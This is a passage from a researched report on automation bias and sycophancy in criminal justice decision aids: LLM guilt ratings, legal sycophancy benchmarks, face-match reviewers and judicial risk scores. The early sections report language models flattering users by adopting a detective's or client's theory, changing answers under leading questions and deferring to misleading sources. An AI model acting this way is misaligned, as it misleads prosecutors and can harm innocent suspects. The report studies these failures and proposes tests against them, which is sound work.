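| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models gave more weight to whatever came last. GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as people, or somewhat more so. GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive, and when nobody asked for an interim rating, order had about a quarter of the effect on it that it had on people.

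Giving an interim rating made people's final ratings more extreme, in the direction of the evidence they had just read. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating of guilt whichever passage came last. In GPT-5.2, it raised the final rating only when the incriminating passage came last. The cause is unclear. The model may be anchoring on its own first number, or any extra question might have the same effect. To test this, Bessis and colleagues propose asking a neutral question at the halfway point.

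The models had to reply with only a number, so the results may not carry over to a tool that writes an analysis before it gives a rating. Random variation is unlikely to explain the results, because the average ratings hardly changed when Bessis and colleagues repeated the basic test at a much lower temperature.

Police software can easily include an interim verdict that no one intended. Suppose a tool rates a robbery case when the arrest report arrives, then rates it again in the same conversation when the suspect produces a receipt. The office using the tool can compare the second rating with one from a new conversation that contains the whole file. If the two differ, the procedure has changed the result, because the evidence is the same.

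### Leading questions in court work

Most court and police staff will use a model for smaller tasks than rating guilt. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests 13 models on four such tasks, based on Korean court decisions: summarising judgments, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and linking evidence to claims. Each item gives the model a statement, such as a proposed summary, and asks whether it is correct. To test for sycophancy, the benchmark pairs a neutral question with a leading one. In one example, the leading version asks whether a summary of the Supreme Court's decision is accurate, but first asks whether the lower court's ruling isn't more persuasive, which has no bearing on the summary's accuracy.

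GPT-5.4 did best on these pairs, with an F1 score of 0.83. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and the average was 0.65. GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 on statements containing invented facts or citations, so even the strongest model did worse on leading questions than on fabrications. But the scores count every wrong answer, including those where the model was wrong under both wordings, and they come from only 35 source items.

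How often the answer changed is a better measure of the effect of wording. The benchmark reports how often a model was right under both wordings, and its average accuracy across them. Twice the difference between those figures is the share of statements on which the model was right under one wording and wrong under the other, which is about 6% for GPT-5.4 and 19% for GPT-4o. Chance explains little of this change, because when the benchmark repeated identical questions, pairs of answers differed only 0.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 2% for GPT-4o. However, the 6% and 19% figures combine leading questions with harmless rewordings, and don't show how often a model moved towards the answer the user seemed to want.

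### How an investigator's theory can return as support

An investigator may state a theory of the case in the request or in an earlier message in the same conversation. The theory may also enter the prompt through an officer's uploaded notes, or through a summary that another program has already based on it. A prosecutor who reads in the resulting memo that the evidence fits the theory may take this for a second opinion, even though the theory helped to produce the memo.

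*DLawBench* (2026), which tests models as lawyers in consultations, found the same problem when the account came from a client instead of a detective. Models adopted the client's account as the premise of their analysis and then used their legal knowledge to support it. This is harder to spot than plain agreement because the law in a memo may be correct even though the model hasn't tested the facts.

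*Sweet Talkers* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that even weakly expressed beliefs can shift a model's answers, and that models give way more readily when they receive conversational feedback than when a task is framed as an evaluation. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes studies in which models accepted a user's wrong suggestion and compounded the error over later turns. A test that uses single messages may therefore understate how much a model's answers shift when a detective discusses a case with it over an afternoon.

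Checking the facts in the memo may not expose the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example from software testing, in which one AI system judged another's work. With or without a hint about the result, the judge confirmed the decisive fact that all 21 files had moved. With the hint, however, it marked the requirement as unmet, based on a reading it described as "debatable", and scored the work at 45%. It had not missed or invented any evidence, but had weighed it differently. Asking for more reasoning may not solve this. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites research in which reasoning reduced biased answers but could also produce justifications that hid the model's agreement with the user.

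A model's support for a theory is informative only if the model is less likely to support a false theory than a true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model supports a detective's stated theory 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The model's support then multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises a 50% chance to 53%. A prosecutor who assumes that the model supports false theories only 10% of the time would multiply the odds by nine and arrive at 90%. The problem grows if the summary, the interview analysis and the charging memo all contain the theory, because the prosecutor may count them as three separate pieces of support when they all repeat one detective's view.

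An experienced detective's belief is sometimes evidence, especially when the detective knows something the file leaves out, so one could argue that an assistant should take it into account. But that knowledge belongs in the file, where the defence can challenge it. The prosecutor can also hear the detective's view directly, and may count it twice if the model's memo already reflects it.

The office can test for this by giving the model the same file in two new conversations, one with the detective's theory and one with a rival theory. If the model finds strong support for both, its support for either is worth very little. A second test should move the theory from the request into an attached document, because models can also rely too heavily on written sources. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered reference texts, for example by changing dates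 or exceptions in legal rules. The models relied too much on the misleading material when answering legal questions, even though their instructions allowed them to disregard it. Larger models tended to be more susceptible. The size of the effect may differ for police notes.

### What changes to the prompt have achieved

General instructions to be careful have a poor record. Bessis and colleagues tried three on their guilt-rating task: act as an impartial legal expert, take time and reason thoroughly, or be prepared to justify the rating from the case. The instruction to reason thoroughly reduced the order effect in GPT-4o by about 0.3 points, leaving most of it in place, and had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating added about 0.4 points to the order effect, roughly doubling it. That instruction and the expert role also made GPT-5.2 more sensitive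 to the interim rating.

Changing the model helped more than any of the three instructions. Without an interim rating, the order effect was a full point smaller in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. But an instruction that helps one model may have no effect on its successor, or a harmful one, so the retest after an upgrade should include the office's standard prompts.

Adding information to the prompt has had mixed results too. Lu and colleagues gave the models one example of each type of decision and tested them on their balanced sample of 100 cases. The share of correct choices between prosecuting and dropping a case rose from 84% to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 82% to 88% for Qwen3.6-Max, a Chinese model. It barely changed for GPT-5.4 and fell by about 1.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding legal definitions of the four decisions helped some models slightly but lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's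 share from 79% to 74%.

Assigning a model a role can have a large effect if the role comes with a task. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, had small open models play both judge and defence lawyer. The judge considered in turn whether the act met the definition of a crime, whether it was justified, for example by self-defence, and whether the defendant was responsible for it. At each stage, the judge gave a provisional answer, the lawyer looked for reasonable doubt, and the judge decided again.

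In a test with equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, adding the lawyer cut wrongful guilty verdicts from 53% to 11% of innocent defendants but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% to 34% of guilty ones. Overall errors fell from about 29% to 22%, but most of the change came from replacing wrongful guilty verdicts with wrongful acquittals. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the threshold for a guilty verdict, not as an aid to better reasoning.

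The innocent defendants in that test were artificial, and models can learn to detect the signs of an invented case, so Jeong and Lee also used 3,412 real acquittals from South Korean criminal cases. One of their models, with the lawyer, still returned guilty verdicts in 17% of them. An earlier system, trained partly on artificial innocent cases, did so in 83%.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. A court that presumes innocence has good reason to accept more wrongful acquittals to get fewer wrongful convictions. A detective who uses the same prompt to decide which leads to drop could rule out a third of the guilty suspects before anyone has investigated them.

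## What reviewers miss when checking face and fingerprint matches

Face and fingerprint matching is well suited to measuring reviewers' miss rates and wrong-overturn rates because researchers can know for certain whether two images come from the same person. Researchers have no comparable set of known correct answers for charging decisions.

### What a search returns

A face recognition program converts each face into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512 of them, then calculates how similar two lists are. As Carragher and Hancock (2022) explain in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, the program reports a match if the similarity score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but rejects more genuine ones. A passport gate compares one pair of faces. In the robbery investigation, the program compares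 the suspect's face with every picture in the database and lists the most similar pictures, often in ranked order and with their scores. Fingerprint databases work in much the same way.

The reviewer then decides which candidate, if any, is the man in the probe image. The program can always find a closest face, even if the database has no picture of him. In an eyewitness line-up, the police know that most of the people are innocent, so a witness who picks one of the innocent people has clearly made a mistake. A candidate list has no such check. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* quotes the psychologists Wixted and Wells, who likened a line-up made up entirely of suspects to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer".

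Comparing faces is hard even when nothing biases the reviewer. In one experiment that Carragher and Hancock summarise, a commercial program picked the eight most similar faces for each probe image from a database of millions. Participants found the right person on 45% of the lists that included that person, and correctly rejected 45% of the lists that did not. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students. In another experiment, novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the lists grew longer.

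### The influence of rank and scores

Dror and colleagues (2012) tested whether a print's position in a list of database search results influences fingerprint examiners. They searched a database for unknown prints and shuffled the results before the examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was the correct print. Starting with the first print is sensible in casework, where it is more likely to be correct than the twentieth. But if a stranger's very similar print comes first, the examiner is more likely to accept it and may spend too little time on the correct print further down.

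Stewart and Kukucka tested face comparison with 149 members of the public. In one of their two tasks, participants compared an armed robber with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the candidate with the score of 98 as most similar to the robber, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84.

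The scores had no detectable effect on whom people identified. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the man with the highest score, 31.8% the man with the middle score and 33.6% the man with the lowest. With so few people, the true share choosing the man with the highest score could plausibly be as high as 43%.

The design also makes it unclear whether the scores caused the difference in the ratings. The first face on the page always scored 98 and the last always scored 84, so participants may have favoured the first face because of its position, as the fingerprint examiners favoured the first print. An agency that hid the scores but kept the ranking might therefore remove only part of the bias, or none of it.

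In the second task, which used biographical labels, 51.2% of participants who picked somebody chose the supposed repeat offender. Another 22.6% chose the man labeled as having a military record, and 26.2% chose the man labeled as being in prison at the time of the robbery. Even this perfect alibi did not make participants less likely to pick him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some noticed he had been in prison but missed the dates.

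The experiment doesn't establish whether a criminal record biases reviewers more than a confidence score does. Only the record affected identifications, but the faces were all of White men in the task with scores and all of Black men in the task with labels, and 69% of the participants were White. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and difficult comparisons leave more room for bias, so the race of the faces may explain some or all of the difference.

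Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. At the end, they had to say which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude the rest but kept them in the analysis. They argue that inattention tends to weaken such effects, which is plausible, since a label can't influence somebody who hasn't read it. But inattentive people also choose carelessly, so the share of participants who picked an innocent man, 74% in one task and 57% in the other, is a poor guide to how often a conscientious examiner would do so.

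### Reviewing a system that is usually right

Some systems give the reviewer an answer rather than a list of candidates. In an experiment by Howard and colleagues (2020), described by Carragher and Hancock, participants rated the similarity of 12 pairs of faces, each labelled "same" or "different", supposedly by a face recognition system. Half of the labels were wrong, but ratings moved towards the label whether it was right or wrong. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) found a similar effect with labels that were right 60% of the time, wrong 20% of the time and "unresolved" for the rest.

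Neither experiment measured the same people's accuracy without labels, so neither could show whether the labels made them more or less accurate overall. The researchers also chose which pairs to label wrongly, whereas a real system makes false matches between strangers it rates as similar. The labels were wrong half the time, and few agencies would buy a system with that error rate.

Carragher and Hancock addressed these problems in five experiments. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces unaided, then another 84, each with a label from a simulated system. The labels came from a real network that had classified every pair correctly. The researchers created errors by reversing some of its answers. In most of the experiments, they reversed the answers closest to the network's threshold.

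| System's accuracy | What participants knew | Their accuracy alone | Their accuracy with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | Its accuracy | 75% | 83% |
| 98% | Its accuracy and a similarity score for each pair | 76% | 87% |
| 93% | Its accuracy | 77% | 84% |
| 93% | That it was right on "most" pairs | 74% | 81% |
| 90%, with errors on easy pairs | Its accuracy | 75% | 83% |
| 90%, with errors on hard pairs | Its accuracy | 77% | 83% |
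| 55% | Its accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| 55% | That it was right on "most" pairs | 76% | 75% |

A good system improved people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but they always did worse than the system alone. In the first row, the system was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, so a participant who copied every label would have made two errors. The average participant made about 14. Even if these included both of the system's errors, the other 12 came from overturning correct labels. The average participant therefore overturned at least 14% of the system's correct labels, despite knowing that it was right almost every time.

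They missed the system's errors too. In the first experiment, accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs was 5 points lower for pictures of the same person, and 15 points lower for pictures of different people, than among people who had judged those pairs alone. Only four pairs had wrong labels, so these figures are rough. More worryingly, accuracy also fell in a later experiment that put the wrong labels on the easiest pairs, which 89% to 99% of people had judged correctly without help. The researchers had expected participants to correct these labels and outperform the system, but participants again did worse than the system.

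A wrong label may draw attention away from the evidence. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) cites research in which incorrect labels led people to look less at the faces, even though the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong.

But participants did not follow the system blindly. The 55% system barely changed their accuracy, even when they had heard only that it was right on "most" pairs. They seem to have had some sense of a system's overall reliability, but little sense of which of its answers were wrong. A reviewer can improve on a good system only by spotting its individual errors.

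Doing better than the system alone is a demanding standard, because a reviewer checking a 98% accurate system has only two errors to correct and could wrongly overturn 82 correct answers. Overall accuracy also treats all errors alike, but in a robbery case a false match can put an innocent man under suspicion, while a false rejection may only lose the police a lead. Some agencies would accept a dozen wrong overturns to catch one false match. But in these experiments, participants who saw the labels overturned many correct answers and were also worse at spotting errors than people who saw no labels.

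A follow-up study from the same laboratory tested whether trust in the system makes a difference. The 160 American participants used a system that was wrong on two of 40 pairs. Their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, still short of the system's 95%. The 130 who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved more than the 30 who did not, but they also missed more of its errors. They accepted 47% of the wrong labels, while the others accepted about 33%. Without labels, both groups made mistakes on about 22% of such pairs. Each person saw only two wrong labels, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it illustrates a problem with judging a review process by its overall accuracy. When a system is right 95% of the time, reviewers can become more accurate overall by trusting it more, while missing more of the errors they are there to catch.

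Fifteen of the 160 got every pair right, including the two the system got wrong. They tended to be good at comparing faces without help, though with only 40 pairs, some may have been lucky.

### When wrong matches are rare

In most of these experiments, half the pairs showed different people, but at a border very few travellers carry somebody else's passport. People who rarely see mismatches become worse at noticing them. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, participants missed about 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were (cited in Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*). Other researchers have found the same effect in professionals.

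A police examiner working through a candidate list sees mostly non-matches, because at most one person on it can be the culprit. But a supervisor who approves the matches that a careful examiner proposes sees mostly correct ones, and so probably works under the conditions in which people miss the largest share of errors. The same applies to anyone who checks the output of a very accurate system. An agency that tests such a reviewer with a set in which half the matches are wrong will probably underestimate the miss rate in ordinary work.

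Mueller and colleagues studied how people judge face pairs with help from a real face recognition system when mismatches are rare. They used 160 pairs of male faces whose ethnic mix resembled London's, and only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants judged each pair without help, then judged it again after seeing the system's output. One group of 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with the threshold for a match at 0.5, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system made no errors, and participants knew that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

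Both groups improved by about the same amount. The system was right about every pair, so participants could have got a perfect score by copying it, but nobody did. The experiment therefore measures only how readily people overturn correct outputs, not how often they miss errors. Participants' answers to a questionnaire about trust in AI did not predict how much they improved.

People who saw only the labels were more inclined than the other group to say that two pictures showed the same person, so they made more errors on the mismatches. The labels may not have caused this lean, because a third group of 111 people, who judged the same faces without hearing about any system, leaned towards "same person" about as strongly. They may all have leaned that way because mismatches were rare, and the scores may have reduced the effect.

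The scores also helped people judge when to be careful. Participants who saw scores changed their confidence only slightly when a score was close to the threshold, whereas those who saw only labels moved towards the system's answer by about the same amount on every pair. In Stewart and Kukucka's results, scores only distorted people's judgements, but those scores were random, whereas these were real. Adding a similarity score made no reliable difference to accuracy in Carragher and Hancock's experiments, perhaps because participants could answer only "same" or "different". Hiding the scores from a reviewer would prevent them from biasing the comparison, but it would also remove a useful warning that the system was close to giving the other answer.

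### Why stricter settings leave harder errors

As systems improve, they make fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder for people to catch. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*. They ran four commercial programs on passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons between strangers. They picked out pairs of strangers that each program would wrongly match at different security settings, ranging from the loosest, where it would match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, to the strictest, where it would match between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

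The reviewers were 801 untrained volunteers. Each judged nine false matches and three genuine ones from one program, without seeing the program's answers, so those answers could not influence them. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loosest settings and 21% of those from the strictest. They also rejected, or were unsure about, a third of the genuine matches, though these were the ones that the programs had scored lowest.

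This is not a reason for an agency to loosen its settings. In a million comparisons between strangers, the loosest range would contain about 900 false matches, and reviewers would accept about 77 of them at the rates above. The strictest range would contain about nine, and reviewers would accept about two. But the agency should be wary of a claim that its reviewers catch more than 90% of false matches if the test used easier pairs than the agency's system produces.

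At the strictest settings, reviewers' results also depended on the program. The published figures imply that they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the programs, 24% from another and 29% from the last, although all four were similarly accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider how well people can catch a program's errors before they buy it. That is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four is weak. Each of these percentages comes from only three pairs of faces, so one pair of unusually similar strangers could account for much of the difference. An agency would need to test many more pairs to compare the programs reliably.

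Conditions in a robbery investigation are likely to be worse than in the experiment, where the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. A police database also holds far more people, so it contains more strangers who closely resemble the man in the probe image. Reviewers may also rely more on the system when the picture is poor. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system's answers influenced people more when the faces were masked.

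### Judging the faces before seeing the answer

The volunteers in that experiment caught about four in five of the hardest false matches without training, so even ordinary reviewers can help. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) shows that a person who is less accurate than the software can still improve the result, provided the two judge the faces separately.

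Phillips and colleagues used existing data from 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners and 32 students, who had rated 84 pairs of faces on a scale from "same person" to "different people". They converted a face recognition program's similarity scores to the same scale, then averaged each person's rating of a pair with the program's score for it. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pair of pictures of one person would get a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen pair of pictures of two people. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

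The program alone scored 0.947. Averaging its judgments with those of each of the 73 people in turn raised the mean score to 0.962. People could help even if they scored up to about 0.09 below the program, because they tended to make some of their mistakes on different faces. But 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the program alone, mostly when the person was much less accurate.

In a second data set, with 184 people and 20 difficult pairs, the program scored 0.958 alone, but its combinations with participants averaged 0.944. The mean rose to 0.975 when Phillips and colleagues used the program alone instead of combining it with the weakest participants. They chose the cut-off for "weakest" using the same data they tested it on, so a new group of reviewers would probably gain less. An agency would also need to know how accurate each reviewer is, which it can't learn from casework where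 nobody finds out the right answer.

Most police forces could not adopt rating averaging immediately, and it makes no one clearly responsible for the final decision. But it helps explain the results of the other experiments. A reviewer who sees the system's label first may abandon a correct judgement of the faces and accept the system's error, or may reject a correct label without knowing that the evidence behind it was strong. In either case, the review loses information from the reviewer or the system.

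### Does expertise protect reviewers?

Most of the participants described so far were members of the public. Whether an agency's own staff would do better depends on which staff do the checking. According to Carragher and Hancock, passport officers have matched faces no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. Mueller and colleagues report that notaries and supermarket cashiers also did no better on average. German passport officers outperformed novices in one experiment, but those who had been in the job longest tended to do worse. Forensic facial examiners, who make slow and detailed comparisons, are reliably better. In the experiment with lists of eight candidates, they beat both the passport officers and the students by about 20 percentage points.

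Comparing faces well and resisting a wrong answer from a computer are different skills. Ng (2024) tested both in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow. The participants were 28 professionals, 17 of them facial examiners, and 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces, then saw an AI label for the pair, rated how much they trusted it and judged the pair again. Half of the labels were wrong, and participants knew only that the system's reliability was unknown.

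| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted (miss rate) | 28% | 32% |
| Correct labels rejected (wrong-overturn rate) | 5% | 12.5% |
| Average trust in wrong labels, out of 100 | 35 | 52 |
| Average trust in correct labels, out of 100 | 55 | 72 |

The professionals did clearly better than the novices when the label was correct, but when it was wrong, their lead shrank to less than four points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. They trusted the system less than the novices did and changed their answers less often, but still accepted more than a quarter of its errors. The label could sway them even when they had committed to an answer before seeing it.

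With 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for professionals. The professionals were also a mixed group, including three facial reviewers, two police investigators and six people with other jobs. The system was wrong half the time, unlike anything an examiner would use at work, and participants faced no consequences for mistakes. Even so, the results suggest that expertise alone is not enough protection.

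Caution may be another advantage examiners have. Stewart and Kukucka cite two studies in which professional examiners were less willing than novices to declare a match, and Ng cites a third that found this particularly with poor images. Ng expected the same tendency but found that professionals and novices leaned towards "match" about equally. Ng suggests this may be because a wrong match in an experiment could not damage an examiner's career, as one in court could.

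A cautious examiner who demands more similarity before declaring a match will accept fewer false matches but also reject more genuine ones, without getting better at telling them apart. That caution would help an innocent man on a candidate list, but it gives no protection when bias pushes examiners away from a match. In Dror and Charlton's fingerprint experiment, experts changed four decisions after receiving misleading case information, and each time they withdrew a match.

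There is little direct evidence on whether experts are less prone to bias than novices. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that compared the two groups directly. In that study, van den Eeden and colleagues (2019) gave experienced crime scene investigators and students misleading information about a mock crime scene, which influenced both groups equally. The fingerprint examiners who favoured the first print in the shuffled lists were also experts.

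An agency should therefore test its reviewers on face pairs with wrong AI labels as well as on unlabeled pairs. A test without labels can identify people who are good at comparing faces, and it would probably have put Ng's professionals well ahead of the novices, but it would not have shown that the two groups accepted wrong labels at nearly the same rate.

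## What judges do with algorithmic risk scores

A risk score is harder to check than a face match, which is either right or wrong even if nobody in the case knows. If a defendant with a predicted 30% chance of a new arrest is not arrested, that doesn't make the score wrong. Researchers can assess a score, and the judges who review it, only over hundreds or thousands of cases. They have done this in real courts, where the decisions had consequences.

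### How a score reaches the judge

Pretrial risk scores help judges decide on bail and often estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date as well as the chance of a new offence. Sentencing scores help judges choose between prison and milder punishments. Most scores are the sum of points for each answer on a checklist, with the points based on the records of earlier defendants.

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial checklist. It uses the defendant's age and eight items of criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date and to commit a new crime, each on a scale from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula, based on local policy, turns these ratings into a recommendation on bail and supervision. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, according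 to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In the robbery case, the suspect's old conviction would count towards the PSA ratings.

Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor calculates the score on a worksheet. If the total falls below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover page recommends an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. The judge has to turn to a later page to find the score, which ranks defendants but does not give their probability of reoffending.

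A judge who sees only the result of a risk assessment may not know what produced it. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their tool and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, being under 30 added 13 points to the Virginia score, while five or more previous incarcerations added nine. A judge who considers youth a reason for mercy could therefore mistake a young man's high score for a sign of a bad record and punish him partly for his age.

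### Two ways for review to fail

Automation bias can lead a judge to accept a wrong score. Somebody may have entered another person's conviction on the worksheet, or the formula may overstate the risk for a whole group of defendants. Contextual bias can lead a judge to override a sound score because of something about the defendant that has no bearing on the decision. Telling judges to rely less on the score may reduce how often they accept wrong ones, but it gives contextual bias more opportunity to affect their decisions.

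Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how Virginia's judges used their discretion. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper compares defendants just below the risk cutoff, who had a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment, with those just above it, who had almost the same risk but no ticked box. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The box clearly influenced judges, but they did not always follow it. They gave an alternative punishment to only 44% of defendants recommended for one, and to 16% of those who were not.

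The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration, and judges appeared to use it less over time. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to judges having aims other than preventing reoffending, and looked for evidence of those aims in how judges' decisions departed from the score. Their online appendix (2023) compares defendants with the same score, the same recommended sentence under state guidelines and the same judge. The differences below are its regression results converted to percentages.

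| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Black | 12% longer |
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |

Not all of these differences are contextual bias. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less culpable, so youth is relevant to a sentence even when it raises the risk of reoffending. Race is not relevant, but the racial gap could reflect risks that judges noticed and the checklist missed. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by adding a second risk score to their analysis, built from more information and with race as a predictor. The gap between Black defendants and others stayed at about 12%.

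That result makes differences in risk an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still reflect factors the data cannot show, such as how cruel a particular fraud was or how good the defence lawyer was. Most of the sentences also followed guilty pleas, in which prosecutors often negotiate the terms, so the gap may not come from judges alone.

Black defendants in Virginia had higher scores on average, so making the score binding probably would not have removed racial disparities. In the working paper's simulations, full compliance might have widened the overall gap slightly. Both the checklist and the people who applied it could add to the disparity, and comparing defendants with the same score isolates what people added.

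### Kentucky's default recommendation

Kentucky has used pretrial scores since 1976, but in 2011 it added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from lower-risk defendants. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes how the economist Alex Albright recognised this as a natural experiment. Because judges already had the scores, researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction.

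Albright found that the recommendation raised the use of bail without money by about half among the defendants it covered. A likely reason is that judges could point to the recommendation if a defendant they released committed a crime, rather than take the blame for releasing him against advice. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac much the same thing. This influence differs from automation bias as usually described, because a judge may follow the recommendation without believing it is more accurate than their own view.

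Albright also found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for White defendants at the same risk level. But in a working paper, Stevenson and Doleac attribute the growth in Kentucky's racial gap after the reform largely to another cause, regional differences in how far judges adopted the recommendations. If the judges who ignored them worked in counties with more Black defendants, the statewide gap would grow even if every judge treated similar defendants alike. To fix that, a state would need to persuade the judges in those counties to use the recommendations, whereas selective overriding by an individual judge is a problem within one courtroom.

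Experiments can remove such regional differences by giving everyone comparable cases. In an online experiment reported by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, risk scores tended to raise lay people's estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for White defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that algorithmic advice generally has modest effects in the laboratory. In one experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice.

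Lay people are a poor substitute for judges because they have no legal training and nobody goes to jail because of their answers. A test on practising judges, summarised in the working paper, is therefore more informative. Skeem and colleagues gave judges written case descriptions and found that risk information widened the gap between the sentences for poorer and richer defendants. The information may have triggered stereotypes about poor people, in which case the judges' reading of the score was open to contextual bias.

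### Why nobody can simply count the judges' errors

To find out whether an override was a mistake, we would need to know what the defendant would have done if the judge had followed the recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 defendants. The judge releases 70, of whom 14 are later arrested, and jails the other 30. Court records don't show how many of those 30 would have been arrested if released. If six would have been, the group was no riskier than the defendants the judge released, and the judge jailed 24 people needlessly. If 20 would have been, the overrides look much better.

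Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects tests of the score, because a study limited to released defendants leaves out the people judges considered too dangerous to release. Cash bail causes a similar problem even when the defendant pays and goes home, because researchers can't see what he would have done with no money at stake.

If cases reach lenient and strict judges almost at random, researchers can use the lenient judges' records to estimate how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this approach to estimate the average risk of misconduct for Black and White defendants in New York City. They attribute about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to judges releasing Black and White defendants of equal risk at different rates, rather than to differences in risk. They found evidence of both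 racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average for their group. Their study measured release decisions in general, not overrides of a risk score.

Another method is a randomised trial. In the invented figures below, judges see the score in a randomly chosen half of cases. An error is either a release that ends in arrest or cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

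| Per 1,000 defendants | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no new arrest | 600 | 620 |
| Released without cash bail, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 260 | 250 |

Because the assignment was random, the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judges with the score released 20 more such people, so they must have imposed 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails. They also released ten fewer people who were then arrested. Providing the score therefore reduced errors by 30 per 1,000 cases, or 3 percentage points, although nobody knows either group's total number of errors.

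### Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials received the PSA in a random half of bail hearings. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data.

Seeing the PSA score made no detectable difference to officials' error rate. It also made them only slightly more likely to agree with its recommendation. In figures from Ben-Michael and colleagues, decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the PSA and 25% with it. Most apparent overrides were therefore disagreements that would have existed without the score.

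In most of these disagreements the official was more lenient than the recommendation, and that leniency was often justified. Following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for defendants who were not White. Llama 3, an open language model, also made harsher decisions than the officials from the same inputs. But seeing the PSA recommendations did not make the officials any better at choosing which ones to reject.

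Whether the human decisions were better overall depends partly on values. Ben-Michael and colleagues could confidently conclude that the human decisions were better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not settle the question.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results for the trial. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, officials with the PSA released 45% without cash bail, compared with 58% for officials without it. Yet across all cases, the rate of new criminal activity did not differ significantly (28% with the PSA and 27% without), nor did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

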